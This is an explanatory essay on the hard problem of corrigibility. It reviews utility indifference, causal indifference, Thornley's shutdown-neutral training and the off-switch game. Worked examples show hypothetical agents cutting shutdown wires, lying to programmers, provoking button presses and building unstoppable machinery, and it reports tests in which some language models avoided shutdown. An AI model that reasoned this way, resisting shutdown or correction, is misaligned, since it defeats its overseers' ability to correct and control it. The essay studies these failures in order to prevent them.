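# Why utility indifference and moral uncertainty fail to solve the hard problem of corrigibility

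## What the hard problem of corrigibility asks for

In AI safety research, an agent is corrigible if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it, alter it or shut it down. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a workshop paper first circulated as a white paper in 2014, introduced the term. Writing a simple program that stops when someone presses a button is easy, but shutdown is harder to ensure when the system is capable enough to notice the button, work out what it does and find ways to keep people away from it.

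The hard problem of corrigibility is to build an agent that welcomes correction because it understands that it may be flawed in ways it cannot see. Two earlier ideas, utility indifference and moral uncertainty, fall short of this. Utility indifference adjusts an agent's goals so that it does not care whether anyone presses its shutdown button. Moral uncertainty leaves the agent unsure which goals are right, so that it has something to learn from people. They fall short for different reasons, which are hard to follow without a fairly exact idea of what the problem requires.

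### Why a maximizer resists correction

The arguments concern an idealized agent called an expected utility maximizer. It has a utility function $U$, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and it has beliefs about how likely each outcome $o$ is after each action $a$. For every available action it computes the probability-weighted average

$$E[U;a]=\sum_{o} p(o;a)\,U(o)$$

and it takes the action with the highest result. Nothing else moves it.

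Suppose $U$ counts paperclips. The machine will make a million if left running, but only a thousand if its makers stop it this afternoon, and it puts the chance of that at one in ten. Leaving the stop button alone is then worth 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 900,100 expected paperclips. Cutting the wire to the button takes time in which the machine could have made 500 paperclips, but it removes the risk, so it is worth 999,500. The machine therefore cuts the wire, and would do so even if the chance of a stop were one in a thousand. $U$ has no term for survival, but survival is useful for making paperclips, as it is for most other things a utility function might count.

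The same calculation applies to new goals. If the makers reprogram the machine to produce staples, the world will contain fewer paperclips, and the machine judges the change by its current utility function. Telling the machine that its goal was a mistake does not help. Soares and colleagues consider an agent that maximizes $U$ and learns that its programmers meant it to maximize another function, $U^*$. The agent can believe this completely and still have a reason to prevent the switch, because the switch scores badly according to $U$. It also has a reason to let the programmers think it already maximizes $U^*$, at least until they can no longer interfere.

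How much depends on the words "by default" is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences. Showing that self-preservation serves one goal does not show that it serves the whole set, so the argument needs further assumptions about what the agent values and how heavily. This seems right about shutdown, but it is a weaker answer on goal change. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an agent with complex and evolving preferences will want them to evolve in its own way. On this argument, an agent that cares a great deal about human wishes might let people switch it off, but it would still rather keep its present way of measuring those wishes than accept a replacement.

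### The four conditions

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they name four things this must include:

1. The agent at least tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least it tells the programmers about the breakage.
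4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct or shut down the system even as it modifies itself or creates new systems, so that any agent it builds is corrigible too.

Soares and colleagues reject the idea of getting all this by adding penalties to the utility function for acts such as deceiving a programmer or blocking the button. An agent that wants $U$ while its makers want $U^*$ still gains by misleading them, and a penalty only directs its search toward ways of influencing their beliefs that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception. Even if the search fails, the makers have built and run a program that looks for ways to defeat them. Soares and colleagues compare this to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. They want an agent in which the incentive to resist never arises.

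They then describe the ideal, which goes beyond the four conditions, as "a system that somehow understands that it may be flawed". In the same paragraph they concede that they are "not even close" to formalizing an agent whose behavior would correspond to such an understanding. The rest of the paper covers a smaller problem, the shutdown problem, in which the only correction is a button that should make the agent stop. They wanted a case simple enough to treat mathematically and did not plan to fit real machines with such buttons. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, has since proved further theorems about why even that case is difficult.

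The button has somewhat distracted readers from the larger question. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* calls the name regrettable and suggests that "preference-learning problem" would have been better. A button press gives the agent one bit of information, which should change what the agent is trying to do. If nobody can describe an agent that takes in that bit without resisting, faking or evading it, there is little reason to expect better with longer, more complicated corrections.

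### The agent that sees itself from outside

The usual statement of the problem comes from *Hard problem of corrigibility*, an entry on Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment. An AI's makers see it as unfinished. They suspect they have made mistakes that they may want to fix, and they would rather the system did not take large or strange actions without asking. The hard problem is to build an agent that reasons about itself in the same way. If it calculates that an action has enormous expected utility, it should treat so large a number as a possible sign of error and take the plan to its makers. It should even allow that it could be wrong about what they would say.

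An agent that solved the hard problem would regard its own goals something like the way a careful surgeon regards her own sponge count. Even when she is sure that no sponge is missing, she lets the nurse count them too, because the nurse's count is meant to catch the mistakes of overconfident surgeons.

This is hard to write down because a maximizer already handles doubt, but in the wrong way. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.6 to $U_1$ being the right utility function and 0.4 to $U_2$. It can compute $0.6\,E[U_1;a]+0.4\,E[U_2;a]$ for each action and choose the largest total. Its doubt affects only the weights, and after computing the totals it acts as decisively as if it had no doubt. If the makers tell it that their own minds are evidence about the weights, a sufficiently advanced agent may, by default, take the makers apart to extract the evidence. Arbital asks for a different sort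 of doubt, in which the agent's formula for how its goals depend on its makers may be wrong in a sense that "isn't just one more kind of uncertainty to be summed over".

Adding a third hypothesis, "my formula is wrong", with a probability of, say, 0.05 does not solve the problem. The agent still needs to know what to do if that hypothesis is true, and whatever it consults to find out is another formula that its makers wrote, so the doubt becomes just another term in the sum. Arbital concedes that the sense of possible error it has in mind is hard to formalize, and this regress is much of the reason.

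The entry nonetheless offers some hope that the problem has a simple core. Human values are complicated, so a machine that served them directly would have to get many details right. The relation between a fallible maker and an unfinished product may be much simpler. The maker may have built the product wrongly and can correct it by watching it and stepping in, provided that the product does not manipulate or dismantle its maker first. This description leaves out what the maker values, so the same principle might apply to aliens building an AI, or to an AI building another AI. The entry suggests that an agent could learn the principle by imagining itself building a smaller AI while prone to various errors, and asking how it would want that AI to behave.

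If such a core exists, the four conditions would all follow from one way of reasoning instead of needing four separate fixes. But if nobody can state the principle formally and check it, developers would have to rely on a trained version. An agent that seemed corrigible while it was less capable than people might then reconsider the principle once it became more intelligent, and behave in some unforeseen way. Arbital proposes keeping specific measures, such as a suspend button that the agent doesn't want to remove, and treating the general attitude as a second line of defense.

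### Three tests

Arbital's description of the hard problem seems to require at least three things of a solution. The entry does not list them, so the division into three and the wording are an interpretation, and other readers might divide them differently.

1. **The agent has a positive reason to accept correction.** In the entry's imagined monologue, the agent regards the outside force that wants to fix its design errors as a good thing. An agent that merely has no objection to correction does not have this attitude. Nor does one that objects but cannot act on it. The test concerns the agent's reason, and it does not require eagerness: Arbital's *Corrigibility*, the parent entry, leaves active help with shutdown out of its basic specification, since makers might prefer a machine that stays passive about the matter.

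2. **The reason survives whatever the agent learns.** The hard problem's entry rules out an agent that draws every update its formula implies and then ignores the programmers. The parent entry adds that an agent should not work out how its makers would best correct it and then carry out the correction itself. It should let them do it. A reason that lasts only as long as the agent's ignorance would fail, and it would fail at the point where the agent had become most capable.

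3. **The reason covers errors in the agent's own rule for learning its goals.** This rule, called the meta-utility function or $M$, fixes which utility functions are possible and what evidence bears on them. People wrote it, so it can be wrong. Imagine that the makers set up an agent to infer what people want from the ratings they give it, and later notice that people give high ratings to flattery. The makers want to change the rule. If the agent treats their protest as one more low rating, it has registered the complaint and missed its content. In the parent entry's words, a corrigible agent understands that its "meta-processes might also be flawed".

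An agent could satisfy the four conditions for years and still fail all three tests, because the conditions mostly describe its behavior, while the tests concern its reasons for that behavior. Makers who know only that an agent has behaved well, and not why, have little basis for predicting what it will do when its abilities or circumstances change.

### Which machines the arguments describe

None of this shows that existing AI systems are expected utility maximizers. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adopts the decision-theoretic picture for the sake of argument but says that nothing in the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to a rule like maximizing expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement doesn't claim that existing systems follow such a rule either. It compares theoretical models that use utility functions to textbook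 exercises about a perfect sphere on a frictionless slope, because anyone who can't solve the exercises will have more trouble with real problems.

In 2025, a writer called Raemon posted *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* to the forum LessWrong, and the main dispute was over whether the exercise is a good guide to the real problem. The post reproduced parts of the supplement, which sets out the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky wrote the 2015 paper. Raemon thought that critics had not really responded to MIRI's arguments, and several responded in the comments. One accused MIRI of mistaking expected utility, which is a model, for reality, and said that the agents people were building from language models had problems, but mostly not this one. Another argued that the standard axioms of rational choice don't describe humans,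 companies or language models well. MIRI's defenders replied that the axioms are still the best available theory of rational agents, and that rejecting their conclusions because the axioms are imperfect would be like rejecting Newton's for the same reason.

Experiments have not settled it. Thorstad discusses a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three of the models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut this rate to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behavior in three leading models by explaining more clearly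 how to comply. Thorstad therefore hesitates to treat the study as strong evidence that models resist shutdown when the request and the reasons for it are clear. In the LessWrong thread, one commenter attributed the resistance to confusion about the task. A member of Palisade Research, which ran the original study, objected that confusion does not explain why resistance rose when the same instructions moved from the user's prompt to the developer's. The dispute matters less for the hard problem than it might appear, because a model that stops when clearly told to has met only part of the first condition, and its reason for stopping remains unknown.

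MIRI is pessimistic about corrigibility. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* recalls workshops with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalist, at which "nobody came up with a really good idea", though it grants that the world has put very little effort into the question. A companion piece, *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, calls corrigibility "anti-natural" because the same thinking that gets around a technical obstacle also gets around a guardrail. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, takes seriously the related worry that an AI's motives will be alien to ours, but is less alarmed because he thinks nobody needs to build a system that pursues long-term goals extremely hard. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that an agent trained to have corrigibility as its only goal might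 avoid the conflict between being useful and being correctable.

Researchers outside the institute also treat the question as unresolved. *The Veto Variable* (September 2026) still describes an agent stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved design problem. Other papers report progress on the smaller task. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a method that reportedly satisfies most of the 2015 requirements for a shutdown button, with an extension for any agents that the agent creates. The method works on any goal, so the agent need not suspect that its goal is mistaken. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves exact corrigibility for a single round of a formal off-switch game and bounds the chance of failure over longer periods. According to the paper, the remaining difficulty is learning accurate measures of the values that the proof relies on. The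 agent's makers could introduce mistakes at that stage, and the agent would need some reason to let them correct those mistakes.

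## How utility indifference works, and why it gives no reason to defer

Utility indifference compensates an agent for whatever it would lose by stopping, so that it expects the same utility whether or not a chosen event, such as a button press, happens. The agent might still have no reason to defer to humans by letting their decision replace its own.

### Armstrong's detonator

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, proposed the idea in *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the first hint of defection. The threat alone does little, because the AI can first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But if the AI counted its own destruction as no worse than a successful defection, taking control would gain it nothing. Since a longer plan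 has more ways to fail, the AI would probably skip that step, and the person could still set off the explosives in time.

The makers could try to write this equality in by hand, but they would need to know what defection is and how much the AI values it. Anyone who knew that would simply forbid defection. Armstrong's method needs no such knowledge. The makers pick a random event $X$, such as a quantum measurement, and wire it up so that the explosives almost certainly go off if $X$ happens. They then group the possible worlds by their history up to that moment. In a group $E$, let $U(E_1)$ be the average utility of the worlds where $X$ happens and $U(E_0)$ the average where it does not. The new utility function $v$ leaves the second kind of world alone and shifts every world $\omega$ of the first kind:

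$$v(\omega)=u(\omega)-U(E_1)+U(E_0)$$

If the worlds with an explosion have an average utility of 5 and the others 80, each explosion world gains 75, so both kinds average 80. Armstrong proves that an agent maximizing $v$ will make the same decisions before $X$ no matter how likely $X$ is.

Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement partly because its probability stays fixed. There was also a technical worry that an AI that became certain of $X$ would have to average over impossible worlds, which means dividing zero by zero. The report also warns that an AI able to rewrite itself might keep the adjustment but defeat its purpose, for instance by placing more value on defection in worlds where the question of $X$ never comes up.

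### A button and two utility functions

Soares and colleagues, Armstrong among them, applied the idea to a model with three steps. The agent takes an action $a_1$. The programmers press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Then the agent takes a second action, $a_2$. The programmers have written a normal utility function, $U_N$, as a first attempt at stating their goals, and they do not trust it. They also have a function $U_S$ that rewards shutting down. (Writing $U_S$ would be hard in practice. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people by dropping the controls of its cranes.) The problem is to combine the two into one function $U$ that meets five desiderata:

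1. The agent shuts down if the programmers press the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise bring a press about.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it maximizes $U_N$.

The simplest combination uses $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S$ if somebody does. Suppose the agent's ordinary plan is worth 100 without a press, shutdown is worth 10, and the chance of a press is 0.4. The plan's expected value is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 64. Lying to the programmers lowers the plan's value to 95 because of lost work, but it also cuts the chance of a press to 0.1. The expected value rises to 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 10 = 86.5, so the agent lies. If shutdown is worth 500 instead, the agent has an incentive to cause a press. The ordinary plan's expected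 value is then 260, but losing the same 5 in work to raise the chance of a press to 0.9 gives 459.5.

Soares and colleagues prove in general that, for any manipulation of this sort that sacrifices some utility, there is a value of shutdown low enough, or high enough, to make it worthwhile. An agent that values shutdown highly but can't reach its own button may do damage on purpose so that people will press it.

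In this example, a shutdown value of exactly 100 removes both incentives. The balance doesn't last, however. If the agent wins a lottery, its prospects under $U_N$ improve and it has a reason to guard the button again. If it suffers a setback, it has a reason to press. The value of shutdown therefore has to move with the agent's prospects, and a correction term $f$ does this. Without a press the agent gets $U_N$. With one, it gets $U_S+f(a_1)$, where

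$$f(a_1)=E[U_N\mid \text{not pressed};a_1]-E[U_S\mid \text{pressed};a_1]$$

The first term gives the agent what it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second subtracts what it expects to get from shutting down. By the time someone presses the button, $a_1$ is in the past, so $f(a_1)$ adds the same amount to every remaining option. The agent therefore chooses the option that ranks highest under $U_S$ and shuts down, as the first desideratum requires.

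To see how the agent behaves before the press, write $q$ for the probability of a press after $a_1$:

$$\begin{aligned}E[U;a_1]&=(1-q)\,E[U_N\mid \text{not pressed};a_1]+q\,\bigl(E[U_S\mid \text{pressed};a_1]+f(a_1)\bigr)\\&=(1-q)\,E[U_N\mid \text{not pressed};a_1]+q\,E[U_N\mid \text{not pressed};a_1]\\&=E[U_N\mid \text{not pressed};a_1]\end{aligned}$$

The probability $q$ has dropped out, so the agent will not give up any $U_N$ just to make a press more or less likely. $U_S$ has dropped out too, so until the agent sees whether the button has been pressed, it behaves exactly like a maximizer of $U_N$ that is sure nobody will press it.

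### The machinery that won't stop

The loss of $U_S$ matters as soon as the agent builds anything. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that starts a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. It can make the machines halt when someone presses the shutdown button, but this takes a little extra time and computing power. Suppose this extra work lowers $U_N$ from 100 to 99, but skipping it would make a shutdown disastrous, lowering $U_S$ from 1 to −1000.

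| First action | $U_N$ if not pressed | $U_S$ if pressed | Correction $f$ | Total, pressed or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the machinery obedient | 99 | 1 | 98 | 99 |
| Don't bother | 100 | −1000 | 1100 | 100 |

The agent doesn't give up the one unit to prevent the disaster. The disaster doesn't lower its utility, because the correction grows by enough to cover the damage and adds the unit it kept. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the gain in $U_N$ and however large the loss in $U_S$. The result also applies to changes in the agent's own code, so utility indifference completely fails to meet the fourth desideratum.

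Arbital's wiki entry *Utility indifference* traces the problem to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility, an argument it credits to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein. Because of that sign, anything that makes shutdown go worse raises the agent's expected compensation by the same amount. The designers could stop the agent from counting on compensation it will recalculate later, but then it would disapprove of the utility function its future self would use.

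### The coin and the arm

The other flaw comes from acting as though nobody will press the button. Suppose the agent watches a coin toss that is worth 10 under $U_N$ if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so $E[U_N\mid \text{not pressed}]$ would be 10, and the agent builds the arm.

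The coin is still fair, but the agent has arranged for bad news to coincide with a press, and after a press it receives the utility it would have expected without one. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. An agent could take wild gambles and have itself shut down after all but the best outcomes. If it couldn't press the button itself, it might commit in advance to doing something destructive after any disappointing outcome, so that people would press the button for it. Conversely, an agent that knew its programmers would stop it after a great success, as measured by the untrusted $U_N$, would have a reason to change the programmers.

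This flaw depends on when the designers set the compensation. In the three-step model, $f$ depends on $a_1$ alone, so the agent receives the same compensation after heads as after tails. Armstrong's 2010 construction groups worlds by their whole history up to $X$. If the coin has landed by then, the agent receives only the value of tails when the button is pressed after tails, so it gains nothing from the arm.

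Soares and colleagues thought managing the news might be fixable if the agent reasoned about counterfactuals instead of simply conditioning on the button staying unpressed. They found the machinery problem "trickier to fix", because compensating the agent for what it loses in a shutdown is central to the technique.

They add that Armstrong's own version of indifference avoids the machinery problem but still leads agents to act as if they had false beliefs, and so to take bad gambles. The claim that it avoids the machinery problem is hard to reconcile with what Armstrong published the same year. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) extends indifference from shutdown to any change of goals. He concedes that the agent may have no motive to preserve the mechanism that updates its values, and suggests that a small tweak might help. He also says that the agent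 will give up anything it may value in the future for a tiny gain now, which he calls a feature of the setup, though perhaps an undesirable one.

### A repair, and what it leaves out

A later variant does better on both flaws. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, call it causal indifference and credit it to a 2016 proposal by Jessica Taylor. The agent maximizes

$$E[U_N\mid do(\text{not pressed})]+E[U_S\mid do(\text{pressed})]$$

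where *do* means that the agent imagines someone setting the button from outside, whatever happened earlier. $U_S$ is back in the sum, so obedient machinery scores 99 + 1 = 100 and disobedient machinery 100 − 1000 = −900. The arm is useless too, since a button set from outside carries no news about the coin, and the unpressed case is worth 5 with or without it.

Carey and Everitt find that an agent of this kind prepares for shutdown and avoids building subagents that can't be stopped. It still has no incentive to keep the human properly informed. Arbital raises the further concern that an agent that ignores the real connections between the button and everything else may end up assigning the actual world a probability near zero.

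Even if somebody solved these problems too, the agent would still fail the first of the three tests, because it would have no positive reason to accept correction. The programmers distrust $U_N$, but the agent's calculation doesn't include their distrust. Before a press, the agent ranks every plan by $U_N$ exactly as it would if $U_N$ were perfect. After a press, it switches to $U_S$ without learning anything about whether $U_N$ was a mistake. It would respond the same way whether a programmer pressed the button after spotting a catastrophe or pressed it by accident.

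Suppose the agent finds evidence that $U_N$ measures the wrong thing. Warning the programmers would make them more likely to press the button, but the agent assigns no value to that, so it won't spend even a second on a warning. The forum post *Learning values versus indifference* similarly argues that an indifferent agent has no incentive either to manipulate or to preserve the process by which it acquires values.

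An early commenter on the Arbital entry objected that utility indifference treats symptoms. As the commenter understood it, people study corrigibility because of a hunch that it should follow from "some kind of intellectual humility" that nobody yet knows how to model, and indifference does not address this "no matter how well it works out". The commenter suspected that properly handling an agent's uncertainty about values would also solve the shutdown button problem, provided that the rest of the control problem had been solved.

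### What indifference is good for

Supporters of indifference can reply that they never claimed it would make an AI humble. Arbital presents the switch between two utility functions as only a subproblem of corrigibility. Armstrong says that an indifferent AI might dismantle the button if it needed the raw materials, and that designers must combine indifference with "more active measures". It still helps if the AI has no motive to attack the one component that can stop it.

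Armstrong also suggests using indifference for an AI that only answers questions. If a random process has a tiny chance of erasing each answer, the makers can adjust the AI's utility so that it chooses its answers as if nobody would read them. It then has no reason to use them to manipulate the reader. Indifference also leaves the AI's beliefs accurate, whereas an earlier suggestion was to make it falsely believe that nobody will press the button.

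Carey and Everitt work out when the original method is enough. They call a human vigilant if she requests shutdown whenever, given the information she has, letting the agent continue would be worse than stopping it. They assume that, whatever the agent does in pursuit of its normal goal, the human remains vigilant, and the agent and anything it has built can still obey. They also assume that each instruction has some chance of being given under every policy, and that shutdown never does net harm, whatever the agent has done beforehand. Under these conditions, they prove that the method, with a suitable penalty for failing to shut down, produces an agent that obeys every shutdown request that actually arises.

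The result depends heavily on the condition that the agent is able to obey. In the machinery example, that condition fails at the first action, and the agent has no reason to make it hold. Designers would have to guarantee it by other means, which seems feasible for a program that can't write software or start other agents, but much less feasible for one that can. The result also covers only behavior. Carey and Everitt chose a behavioral definition because people can test it without looking inside the agent, and they acknowledge that corrigibility as Soares and colleagues described it is partly about intentions.

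### Preferences that stop at shutdown

The current work closest in spirit to utility indifference is Elliott Thornley's, which aims to replace indifference with a lack of preference that persists when payoffs change. An agent indifferent between a short run that collects 50 coins and a long run that collects 50 will prefer the long run as soon as it offers 51, which is why $f$ needs constant adjustment. An agent with incomplete preferences can lack a preference between the two runs whether the long one offers 50 coins, 51 or 5,000, while still preferring 51 coins to 50 when the runs are equally long. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs, or "trajectories", of the same length.

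In real choices, the agent can seldom be sure how long it will run. Suppose it collects 10 coins if people shut it down early and 50 if they shut it down late. Resisting costs one coin in either case but raises the chance of a late shutdown from 0.2 to 0.9. An ordinary maximizer expects 18 coins from allowing shutdown and 45 from resisting, so it resists. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each shutdown time. Allowing shutdown yields 10 coins rather than 9 if shutdown comes early, and 50 rather than 49 if it comes late, so the agent allows it. Thornley accepts that such an agent could still manage the news, but expects that what it would have to give up to bind itself in advance would discourage this.

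Thornley and colleagues, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), trained simple agents to move around small maps made of squares (gridworlds). The training reward shrinks when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length, so the agent learns to vary the length at random while collecting what it can within each run. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the training to language models and tested them on unfamiliar questions in which they could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. In one version of the results, the average probability of doing so fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. A post on the same work, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, covers four models. The share of answers that influenced shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than in models trained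 with a conventional reward, and 17 to 27 points lower when there was little to gain. The training clearly has an effect, but the models are not yet neutral about their own shutdown, because they still sometimes give something up to influence it.

Thorstad objects that the method carries a high "safety tax" in lost performance. In one of his examples, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button, and the longer game has more coins within reach. An ordinary agent learns to extend the game. A neutral agent extends it only some of the time, and would still choose at random if the longer game offered a thousand times as many coins. The gridworld scores don't reflect this loss. Each score is the number of coins an agent collects divided by the most it could have collected in a run of that length, so a perfect short run and a perfect long run score the same. On this measure, Cullen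 and colleagues report scores 11% and 18% higher than those of conventionally trained agents. Thorstad notes that they are aware the measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

Thornley had answered part of this before Thorstad's paper appeared. He argued that competent agents in the real world will always see some chance of each possible length, whatever they do, so they won't pick lengths at random and can still invest in later benefits. He grants that a neutral agent may be reckless, for example by stealing a little money for its user even if the theft makes an early shutdown almost certain, because it gives no weight to the time it stands to lose. But people can shut it down and retrain it to care about not stealing. That seems a fair defense of the method as a safety measure, but it concedes Thorstad's main point, since the agent ignores something that matters to the people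 it works for.

The approach also gives the agent no reason to want correction. Thornley intends it as a backup for cases where other training has failed, and it is attractive partly because it should work even on an agent that cares only about paperclips. Such an agent would let people switch it off because it would not give up a single paperclip to run for longer, but it would have no more doubt than before about the value of paperclips.

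## Why an agent unsure of its goals may defer

An agent with moral uncertainty is unsure of its goals. Its makers tell it to serve a person's utility function but don't tell it what that function is. If the person objects to a plan, that is evidence that the plan is bad by the agent's own standard. The agent therefore has a positive reason to accept correction, which an indifferent agent lacks.

### The off-switch game

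Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, put this idea into a small model with a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action $a$ that would be worth $U_a$ to the human. The human knows $U_a$ but can't write it down, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human. The payoff is $U_a$.
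- It can switch itself off. The payoff is 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, for a payoff of $U_a$, or switches it off, for a payoff of 0.

Both players get the same payoff, because the robot's goal is the human's utility. The game lasts one round, asking does not reduce the payoff, and the robot has no other way to learn $U_a$.

The main theorem rests on two assumptions. The human is rational, meaning that she allows the action exactly when $U_a$ is zero or more. The robot is unsure whether the action is good, meaning that it gives some probability to $U_a$ being positive and some to its being negative. Proposing the action is then strictly better than either alternative. A rational human turns every bad outcome into 0 and leaves the good ones alone, so the robot's gain from proposing, compared with its best alternative, is

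$$\Delta=E[\max(U_a,0)]-\max(E[U_a],0)$$

If the robot would otherwise have acted, $\Delta$ is the expected harm that the human's veto prevents. It is positive even when the robot is very confident in its plan, as long as the plan could cause some harm.

This reason to defer disappears if the robot treats the human's choice as random. Suppose the action is worth 10 on average, and the robot believes the human will allow it with probability 0.6 whatever its value. Proposing is then worth 6 and acting at once is worth 10. If the action is worth −10 on average, proposing is worth −6 and switching off is worth 0. Either way, the robot does better by deciding for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this case to the results on utility indifference. The robot values the switch only because a rational human is more likely to press it when the action is bad. Without that connection, the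 robot would average over its guesses and act on the result, like the earlier maximizer with two candidate utility functions.

### Booking a hotel

Stuart Russell, a coauthor of the paper, later illustrated the theorem with an AI assistant called Rob deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. At first, Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Neth repeats the calculation with a more confident Rob, whose range runs from −10 to 90. The bottom row of this table adds a Rob that sees no chance of a bad outcome.

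| Rob's range for the value of booking | Book at once | Let Alice decide | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 0.6 × 30 = 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 100 | 50 | 1 × 50 = 50 | 0 |

In the bottom row, Rob still doesn't know how much Alice would like the hotel, but it is sure she wouldn't dislike it. Deferring therefore adds nothing. If Alice refused by mistake once in a hundred times, deferring would be worth only 49.5, and Rob would book without her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern when the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve. The incentive to defer goes to zero as the curve narrows, and deferring is optimal for a robot certain of $U_a$ only if the human is perfectly rational.

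Designers can't solve this problem just by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. In a version of the game where the robot first gets noisy evidence of the human's preferences, it produces the most value when its uncertainty matches that evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful, and its usefulness falls faster when it has more actions to choose from.

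### Listening and obeying

People make mistakes, and sometimes a machine should take that into account. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, work out when to defer for any belief the robot might have and any rate of human error. In the simplest case, let $p$ be the probability that the action is good, $G$ its average value if it is good, $L$ the average loss if it is bad, and $\varepsilon$ the chance that the human decides wrongly. Acting at once is better than deferring when

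$$p\,\varepsilon\,G>(1-p)(1-\varepsilon)\,L$$

The left side is the value lost when the human mistakenly refuses a good action, and the right side is the harm she prevents by correctly refusing a bad one. In the first hotel case, Alice could be wrong up to 31% of the time before Rob would do better by booking without asking. In the second case, the limit is about 1.2%, the figure Neth gives.

A human could easily err that often. Rob might mishear Alice, or she might be lying, perhaps to herself. The exact figure holds only if she is as likely to err when much is at stake as when little is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who errs mostly when the choice hardly matters, and in that case Rob would keep deferring until Alice was wrong about 8% of the time. But Neth is still right that Rob will book without Alice if it is confident enough, however rarely she errs.

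Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem about the off-switch game to one the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967, that free information never makes an expected utility maximizer worse off on average. Neth points out that Good's theorem is about an agent that learns something and then chooses freely. An agent that defers in the off-switch game also gives up some of its choices, because it can't go ahead if the human says no.

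Good's theorem gives Rob a reason to listen to Alice, but no reason to let her decision stand. The difference shows up if her answers in the second hotel case are wrong 2% of the time. When she says no, Rob calculates an 84% chance that she doesn't want the hotel. But a hotel she wants is worth 45 on average and one she doesn't want is worth −5, so booking is still worth about 2.8, and Rob books it. Asking and obeying would be worth 39.7. Asking and then deciding for itself is worth 40, the same as never asking, because Rob books the hotel whatever she answers.

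Neth also argues that some agents would not value learning. An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases, or one whose probabilities are imprecise, may avoid information because it could be misled. Designers could choose not to build such agents, but a related problem would be harder to avoid. Good's theorem requires an agent to be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable, and a sensible machine would allow for faults in its own workings. Even a small doubt about its updating can make it rational for an agent to refuse free information in some situations. Misleading answers still seem the more serious problem, because they can stop even a flawless reasoner from deferring.

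A robot may not defer even to a perfectly rational human if it knows something she doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. Code for 1.0 is worth 3 on 1.0 and −1 on 2.0. Code for 2.0 is worth 5 on 2.0 but −5 on 1.0, which it crashes. If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve on 2.0 and refuse on 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. If it runs code for 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for 2.0, the average rises to 1.75. The paper also shows that giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less.

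Some apparent mistakes may be choices between options that the person can't compare. She may pick one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a robot that expects her always to have a preference will take her for partly irrational. The robot then has less reason to defer to her, although she has made no error.

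### A misplaced sign

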